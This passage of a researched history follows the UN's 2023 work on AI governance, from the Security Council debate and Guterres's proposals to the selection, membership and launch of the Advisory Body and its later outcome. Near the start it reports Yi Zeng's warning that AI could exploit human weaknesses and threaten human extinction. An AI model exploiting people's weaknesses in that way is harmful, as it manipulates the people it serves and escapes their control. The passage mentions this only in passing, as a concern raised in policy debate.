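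Zeng argued that existing AI systems process information without understanding it, so nobody should trust them with life-and-death decisions or let them conduct diplomacy. He still thought that both near-term and long-term AI carried a risk of human extinction, because people had found no way to stop AI from exploiting their weaknesses. He wanted the UN to play a central role in governing AI, and he suggested that the Council consider a working group on AI for peace and security. The group was the only new body proposed that morning that the Council could have created itself, but no Council member took up the suggestion.

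### Was the Council the right forum?

Russia did not think the Council should take up AI. Its representative, Dmitry Polyanskiy, found no "concrete arguments" in the British note for a link between AI and international security, and said that experts would need years to work out the risks. Experts were already meeting in specialised forums, such as the talks on autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, and he did not want the Council to duplicate their work. He also read out an AI system's answer to the question of whether AI threatens peace, and concluded that it supported his position. But the answer listed cyberattacks, autonomous weapons and disinformation as threats, which supports the British case better than his.

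He had a point about the note, much of which lists things AI might do, but it does contain some evidence. In a 2022 survey that Woodward cited, nearly half of UN peacekeepers said false information severely affected their work and threatened their safety. The problem existed before generative AI, which could plausibly make it worse by making fakes easier to produce.

Brazil's ambassador raised a better objection, that AI was mostly a civilian technology and members should not "overly securitize the topic". He considered the General Assembly, where every state has a seat, the best place for a long-term discussion. Ghana agreed that the wider membership should develop the principles, because it would be hard to limit AI without a global consensus. Switzerland wanted the Council to monitor threats from AI but follow the Assembly's lead on the legal framework. The Assembly created the UN's permanent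 bodies on AI two years later.

Several members were open to involving the Council. Malta saw an "anticipatory role" for it, Albania wanted it to help assess risks, and China suggested that it study the effects of AI in conflicts. The United States welcomed further discussion, including of when the Council should act against misuse. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, later counted the meeting among the events of 2023 that ended the weapons convention's status as the only forum for diplomatic talks about AI, so these talks were already moving beyond the specialised forums that Russia preferred.

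### A new body, and who would write the rules

No member endorsed the new entity. Russia came closest to rejecting it. Polyanskiy opposed "supranational oversight bodies for AI" and rejected rules that one country imposed beyond its borders. He wanted states to lead on regulation and to reach any universal agreement as equals. He accepted that companies could regulate themselves, provided they obeyed the law of each country where they operated.

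China was more positive about the UN. Its ambassador, Zhang Jun, supported "the central coordinating role of the United Nations" and said that many of Guterres's proposals deserved study. He repeated that China was willing to promote an international mechanism open to all countries. But he wanted each country to be free to build a system suited to its own conditions, which leaves limited room for an inspectorate. He argued that developing countries should have more say, and accused "certain developed countries" of forming exclusive clubs and obstructing other countries' technology. He was presumably referring to the American, Japanese and Dutch export controls that kept certain AI chips and chip-making equipment from China.

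The United States representative said nothing about the entity. He described domestic voluntary guidelines for companies and a proposed political declaration on the military use of AI, which he encouraged all states to endorse. He wanted to work with companies and civil society as well as governments, and said that no state should use AI to "censor, constrain, repress or disempower people".

Cleverly, speaking for the United Kingdom, set out four principles for AI: it should be open, responsible, secure and resilient. He said Britain would build on existing initiatives and named many, including work at UNESCO and the ITU and the G7's Hiroshima process. He then promoted the British summit. France called the UN an "irreplaceable framework" but also pointed to work in the European Union and the Council of Europe.

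Some elected members wanted more legal regulation of AI than the permanent members did. Ecuador argued that ethical principles were not enough and called for a legally binding framework. Gabon wanted the UN to develop rules with "appropriate control mechanisms". Mozambique was willing to negotiate a treaty to govern and monitor AI if credible evidence of an existential risk emerged, a condition similar to Stewart's in June. The United Arab Emirates urged states to agree on rules quickly but avoid rigid ones that would hold back emerging economies.

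Members also disagreed about how much influence companies and researchers should have. Japan and Switzerland wanted them involved in making the rules, an approach that fits a multi-stakeholder advisory body, whereas Russia wanted governments to be in charge.

The Millennium Project's *UN Security Council meeting on Artificial Intelligence on July 18, 2023* concludes that all members but Russia "seemed to endorse" a global framework provided by the UN. This overstates support from the United States and the United Kingdom, which treated the UN as one forum among several. A state could also want a UN framework without wanting a new UN organisation. Outside the Council, the Simon Institute, a think tank that works on the UN, recommended that month "avoiding hurried moves and rushed proposals for new institutions", according to The Organization for World Peace's *Secretary General Proposes New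 UN Agency To Mitigate AI Risks*.

None of the 15 members mentioned the advisory board. China came closest when it supported Guterres's efforts "to hold in-depth discussions among all parties". Ghana and Russia both cited the Roadmap, where the plan for the board began, but Ghana listed it among existing work and Russia cited its figures on unequal internet access. The Emirates recalled that they and Switzerland had proposed the group that became the High-level Panel on Digital Cooperation, the board's predecessor. This silence is weak evidence of indifference, because diplomats usually bring prepared speeches and Guterres had not asked them to approve anything.

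### The New Agenda for Peace

On 20 July, Guterres launched another *Our Common Agenda* policy brief, *A New Agenda for Peace*, whose main points on AI he had already given the Council. In it, the United Nations made three recommendations to member states on AI:

- develop national strategies for the responsible design and use of AI, in line with humanitarian and human rights law
- negotiate norms for military AI, with industry, academia and civil society taking part
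- agree on a global framework to strengthen oversight of AI and other data-driven technology in counter-terrorism

A separate recommendation was for a treaty by 2026 to ban lethal autonomous weapons that work without human control and to regulate other autonomous weapons.

The new AI organisation appears in paragraph 76, outside the formal recommendations. There Guterres asked states to consider the experience of the IAEA, ICAO and the IPCC and to develop "a tailored approach", including the "possible creation of a new global body". This is more tentative than his speech to the Council. He was also careful at the launch, where he welcomed calls "to consider" such a body and said that he was convening the advisory group "to inform discussions" (Guterres, 2023, *Launching New Agenda for Peace Policy Brief*).

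### What changed for the Advisory Body

The Council gave the Advisory Body no mandate, and Guterres, who had announced it in June, did not need one. His speech on 18 July gave the body a tighter deadline and a larger purpose. In early June he had promised only to "start work" on it by the end of the year. Now it had to report by then, and he had not yet appointed any members. He also called it a "first step" straight after welcoming the idea of a new UN entity, which made it likely that people would judge its report partly by what it recommended about institutions.

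The debate mattered more for the proposed AI agency than for a treaty, because Russia could not have vetoed a treaty that other states negotiated among themselves. But an agency that reported violations to the Security Council, as the IAEA does, would have depended on a body where Russia has a veto, and Russia had just opposed international oversight of AI. An advisory group that Guterres appointed himself would not depend on the Council.

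## Choosing the members and launching the body, August–October 2023

### The call for nominations

Guterres had promised the Security Council that the body would report by the end of 2023, but it had no members yet. His Technology Envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, opened a public call for nominations in August and closed it on the 31st.

Anyone could nominate an expert or put themselves forward. On its call page, *Multistakeholder Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence*, the UN asked for "leading, relevant expertise" in AI governance or in a field that uses AI. Experts could come from government, industry, civil society or academia. The UN wanted a mix of regions, genders, ages and disciplines, and said it would judge nominees on their "suitability, capacity and willingness to contribute", though it did not define suitability.

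Gill's office sent governments a separate, more detailed call. According to TIME's September 2023 article *How the U.N. Plans to Shape the Future of AI*, this call contained the body's terms of reference, including a maximum of 32 members and the deadlines for its reports.

Civil society groups complained about the pace and the missing information. In Global Partners Digital's *High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a letter to Gill, 28 signatories wrote that three weeks was too short for groups to nominate people jointly, which would require forming a committee, collecting names and reviewing them. Without that work, they argued, less prominent candidates would probably lose out. They asked for six more weeks, guaranteed seats for civil society, and publication of the criteria and nominations.

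They also objected that the call said only that civil society "may" be included, although Guterres had listed it among the members in the Roadmap. This was a little unfair, since "may" also applied to experts from government, industry and academia. Their complaint about the criteria was stronger, because governments, unlike the public, could see what kind of body they were nominating people for.

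The UN kept to its deadline. A six-week extension would have moved it to mid-October, and Gill wanted the body to hold its first meeting that month. He had little time to spare because a report had been promised by December.

### Papers and money

A call for papers stayed open until 30 September. Papers of about 2,000 words could cover the main issues in global AI governance, existing governance efforts, or governance models, including new ones. A planning committee would read the papers and use them as background for the members. People who had missed the nominations could still contribute this way, though only to the preparations.

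The UN also needed money, and its paper *High-Level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence* asked for outside support for the body's operations and its secretariat, which was part of Gill's office. The UN had already relied on Finnish money for the consultation on digital cooperation a few years earlier. The appeal included no budget and set no limits on who could contribute, so in principle a government or company with a stake in the recommendations could have helped to pay for them.

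### From 2,000 nominations to 39 members

On 30 August, a day before the deadline, Gill told TIME that the public call had produced more than 1,600 nominations. He expected over 2,000 once he had added those from governments. The UN's *About the UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on AI* later also gave a total of over 2,000, so about one nominee in fifty got a place.

Gill said that his office would draw up a shortlist with input from other UN organisations, and that Guterres would choose the members from it. The day before the launch, however, a senior UN official told reporters that Gill's office had selected the group, with input from organisations such as UNESCO (Henshall, 2023, *What the U.N.'s AI Advisory Group Will Do*). The two accounts are compatible if Guterres mostly accepted his envoy's recommendations. Guterres made the formal decision, but reducing 2,000 names to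 a shortlist was most of the selection.

Guterres then named 39 people instead of 32, and the UN did not explain the increase in its launch documents. The increase may have come late, because on launch day the Mozilla Foundation's *Dr. Abeba Birhane Named to UN Secretary-General's AI Advisory Body* (2023) still gave the number of experts as 32, chosen from 1,800 nominations. United Nations University's *Senior UNU-CPR Data Scientist Appointed Research Lead for New UN Advisory Body* gives 38, presumably because it leaves out Gill, who was also a member. The most likely reason for the extra places is that they made it easier to balance regions, sectors, ages and genders all at once, but this is a guess.

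TIME had already asked Gill whether the planned body might be so unwieldy that its secretariat would end up with too much influence over the reports. He replied that the secretariat would not seek to influence the findings. By the end of October the body had seven more members than planned, and its members included the head of the office that housed the secretariat.

### The terms of reference

The terms of reference that TIME saw and Gill confirmed required two reports. The first, due by 31 December 2023, had to outline the options for governing AI internationally. The second, due by 31 August 2024, could include "detailed recommendations on the functions, form, and timelines" for a new international agency.

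The word "may" meant that the members could design an agency, argue against one or leave the subject alone, and still do their job. Guterres did not have to commit himself to an agency that only states could create. Governments that liked the idea could see that it was still under consideration, and there was no decision yet for its opponents to contest.

The wording was not quite neutral, though. "Functions, form, and timelines" are details someone needs after deciding to build an agency, and the passages TIME published mention no other kind of institution. Aki Enkenberg, who led work on digital cooperation at Finland's foreign ministry, called this a "hasty move". He thought existing UN bodies could do much of the work, and that the UN should have looked for gaps before suggesting a new agency. Finland had helped to recommend the Advisory Body in 2020, so it was unlikely to oppose the body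 itself.

Gill denied that the terms favoured an agency. But his comment in the same article about the Summit of the Future, due in September 2024, supported Enkenberg's worry about where the work was heading: "That would be the right moment for this agency to be created."

Gill had no fixed design in mind. He had studied the history of the IAEA and told TIME, "I don't believe there's a cut and paste." He saw a possible role for a UN agency in joint research on AI safety, similar to CERN, the European physics laboratory, and thought international control could expand later if the risks grew. Bill Drexel of CNAS, the American think tank, similarly suggested to TIME a body that would ask very little of its members at first and grow if governments became willing. He thought it might take a serious AI incident to make them willing, because cooperation on dangerous technologies was at a "30-year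 low". Like Guterres, Gill accepted that a watchdog would have to come from member states, according to Fox News' *UN tech chief discusses AI advisory group, possible watchdog agency*.

### Guterres at the General Assembly

Guterres was more guarded when he addressed the General Assembly on 19 September than he had been in July, when he welcomed calls for an entity that would administer "mechanisms of monitoring and governance". According to the UN text of his September speech, he said "some have called for consideration of" an entity that could be "a source of information and expertise for Member States". He again named the IAEA, ICAO and the IPCC as possible models, though only the IPCC exists mainly to supply information. He said the UN was ready to host discussions, "depending on the decisions of Member States".

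According to the Washington Times (2023), a key message of the speech was that leaders should quickly consider an organisation like the IAEA. Some newspapers had similarly emphasised the IAEA when reporting his remarks in June. He had mentioned it, and it was the example readers were most likely to recognise.

Many other leaders talked about AI that week. Guterres recalled that only two had mentioned it when he raised the subject in 2017. *UNGA General Debate speeches on AI*, an online collection of the relevant passages, found "surprisingly strong support" for taking the risks seriously. It listed Israel and the United Kingdom among the countries that wanted serious global action, and described Malta as completely dismissive.

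Guterres promised to appoint the Advisory Body "this month". Gill had already told TIME that it would first meet in October, and his timetable proved more accurate.

### The launch

Guterres presented the body at UN headquarters in New York on 26 October. In the United Nations' *Press Remarks Launching High-Level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), he asked it for preliminary recommendations by the end of the year in three areas:

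- the international governance of AI
- a shared understanding of its risks and challenges
- ways to use AI to speed up progress on the Sustainable Development Goals

The recommendations would feed into the negotiations on the Global Digital Compact. The members would serve in a personal capacity, and Secretary-General António Guterres asked them to consult widely and openly. The United Nations' *Stressing Artificial Intelligence Could Power Extraordinary Progress for Humanity* includes a line he added when he spoke, on consulting his Scientific Advisory Board.

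The press release for the launch, *UN Secretary-General launches AI Advisory Body on risks, opportunities, and international governance* (2023), lists "building a global scientific consensus on risks and challenges" among the body's immediate tasks. This was a lot to ask in two months. The IPCC takes several years to produce each of its main assessments, and it can draw on a much larger scientific literature.

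Guterres's remarks were much closer to the Roadmap than to his July speech to the Security Council. He set aside "doomsday scenarios" and talked about disinformation, bias, surveillance and fraud. He also warned that a handful of companies and countries held most of the expertise in AI, which could leave developing countries further behind.

Guterres did not mention an agency, and reporters could not ask him about one. According to the United Nations' *Daily Press Briefing*, his spokesman had announced beforehand that he would not take questions, but that Gill and other officials would stay behind to talk. One reporter asked Gill how the experts could get on top of disinformation when governance always lags behind the technology. According to UN News' *New UN Advisory Body aims to harness AI for the common good*, he answered that their up-to-date expertise would help to narrow the gap. The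 news agency IANS, whose story ran as Telangana Today's *Guterres launches panel on AI headed by ex-Indian diplomat* (2023), quoted him as saying that the body would look for gaps in existing efforts and ask how these efforts could be "better networked together", which is roughly the analysis Enkenberg had wanted.

An agency was still possible. Gill told Henshall that if the political will existed at the Summit of the Future, the body's recommendations could guide the form an agency took. Guterres may have left the agency out of his remarks because no member of the Security Council had endorsed a new entity in July, though nobody at the UN gave that as the reason.

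The members met for the first time the next day, 27 October. Their co-chairs were Carme Artigas, Spain's secretary of state for digitalisation and AI, and James Manyika, a senior vice president at Google. Manyika recalled "an intense deadline" at a discussion in Davos the following January, according to a United Nations transcript.

### Who the members were

The United Nations' *Secretary-General's Advisory Body Members* (2023) lists the members' posts, which show the sectors they came from, although a few belong in more than one. Sixteen worked at universities or research institutes. Nine held posts in a government, parliament or court, among them the artificial intelligence minister of the United Arab Emirates. Six came from companies and four from foundations or civil society organisations. The other four were an Israeli health-care executive, a French digital anthropologist, an Egyptian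 legal consultant active in internet governance, and Gill.

Five of the six company members worked in technology, at Microsoft, Google, OpenAI, Hugging Face and Sony. The sixth, Ian Bremmer, runs the political-risk consultancy Eurasia Group. OpenAI's Mira Murati joined five months after her company proposed an agency like the IAEA. Nobody on the list worked for a Chinese company, and China's two members were academics. One of them, Yi Zeng, had briefed the Security Council in July. Jaan Tallinn is listed as a co-founder of a research centre in Cambridge, but he also co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which had helped propose the body.

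Civil society got seats, as the letter's signatories had asked, but no member was listed as holding a post at an organisation that had signed it.

The UN assigned each member except Gill to a country, apparently by nationality or origin. It counted Murati under Albania and Manyika under Zimbabwe. The regional balance looks different when members are grouped by where their employer or institution is based.

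| Region | Members by listed country | Members by location of institution |
|---|---|---|
| Western Europe, North America, Israel and New Zealand | 14 | 20 |
| Asia, including the Gulf | 11 | 10 |
| Africa | 6 | 4 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 4 | 3 |
| Eastern Europe and Russia | 3 | 1 |

The list has three members from the United States, but nine members worked for American institutions. Nationality still matters, because someone who grew up in Zimbabwe or Ethiopia may notice things that colleagues from California miss. But Guterres had worried in the Roadmap that developing countries lacked a voice in AI governance, and a Google executive from Zimbabwe gives that country's government and researchers little voice. Whether members are counted by nationality or by employer, the body was far more diverse than the G7.

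At the briefing before the launch, reporters asked the senior UN official about conflicts of interest. The official replied that "impartiality will come about organically" because the members would bring various interests. This is a weak answer. Opposing interests can check each other, but members from the technology companies might agree among themselves that, for example, binding rules would be a mistake, and they would know more about unreleased systems than the other members. Members serving in a personal capacity still have their salaries and shares. The official could have promised public declarations of interests, but Henshall does not report any such promise.

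The UN still had good reason to include the companies, because they hold much of the evidence about advanced AI. Five of the 39 members were technology executives, so they could not have outvoted the rest.

### The other announcements that week

On the day of the Advisory Body's launch, the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, announced what he called "the world's first AI safety institute". The institute would examine and test new types of AI, which the Advisory Body had neither the staff nor the access to do. Four days later, G7 governments published a voluntary code of conduct for AI developers, and US President Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI. According to SiliconANGLE's *UN forms AI advisory board* (2023), OpenAI also set up a team that week to identify risks in its models.

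The British summit followed at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration on the risks of advanced AI. Guterres attended, argued that oversight of AI should rest on the principles of the UN Charter and on human rights, and called for a "sustained and structured" conversation (Global Issues, *At UK's AI Summit, Guterres says risks outweigh rewards without global oversight*, 2023).

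The UN may have timed its launch to come before the Bletchley summit, since Guterres had said in June that "serious work" must precede such a meeting. But Gill was planning for October by the end of August, and the end-of-year deadline would have required a start around then anyway. Neither the UN nor the British government linked the two announcements of 26 October, and the shared date was probably a coincidence. If Guterres did want his experts to do preparatory work for the summit, he left them too little time, because they first met only five days before it.

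The UN could offer a wider membership. In its final report, the UN High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence looked at seven prominent initiatives outside the UN, including the Bletchley declaration and a G7 statement from 2023. Seven countries were party to all of them, and 118 were party to none.

### What became of the agency

The word "may" had left the Advisory Body free not to recommend an agency, and its final report of September 2024 did not recommend one. Gill told reporters that an agency was not needed for now, "but it's not saying that we would never need something like that". He said the members wanted the possibility studied, according to ABC News' *UN experts urge United Nations to lay foundations for global governance*. They proposed a scientific panel, a twice-yearly policy dialogue and a small AI office in the Secretariat, along with arrangements for standards,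 funding, training and data. The United Nations' *Governing AI for Humanity press release* calls such proposals "light institutional mechanisms". Gill's denial that the terms of reference would tilt the result seems more credible now than it did in 2023.

The General Assembly created the scientific panel and the dialogue in August 2025. Digital Watch's *Independent UN AI panel formed to guide evidence-based global governance* reports that more than 2,600 people applied for the panel's 40 places. This time Guterres only proposed the names, and the Assembly appointed the members for three years from 12 February 2026, according to IISD's *UN Secretary-General Proposes Experts to Serve on Scientific Panel on AI*. The procedure again drew criticism. Global Partners Digital (2025) had welcomed a draft with an independent committee to help oversee the selection, but called the next draft "a clear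 regression". The panel resembles the IPCC because it assesses evidence, which it presents to the dialogue. Neither the panel nor the dialogue can inspect a company or bind a state. By late 2026 states had not created an agency like the IAEA. Researchers are still studying how one might check compliance, for example in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* and *The Open-Weight Paradox*, both from 2026.
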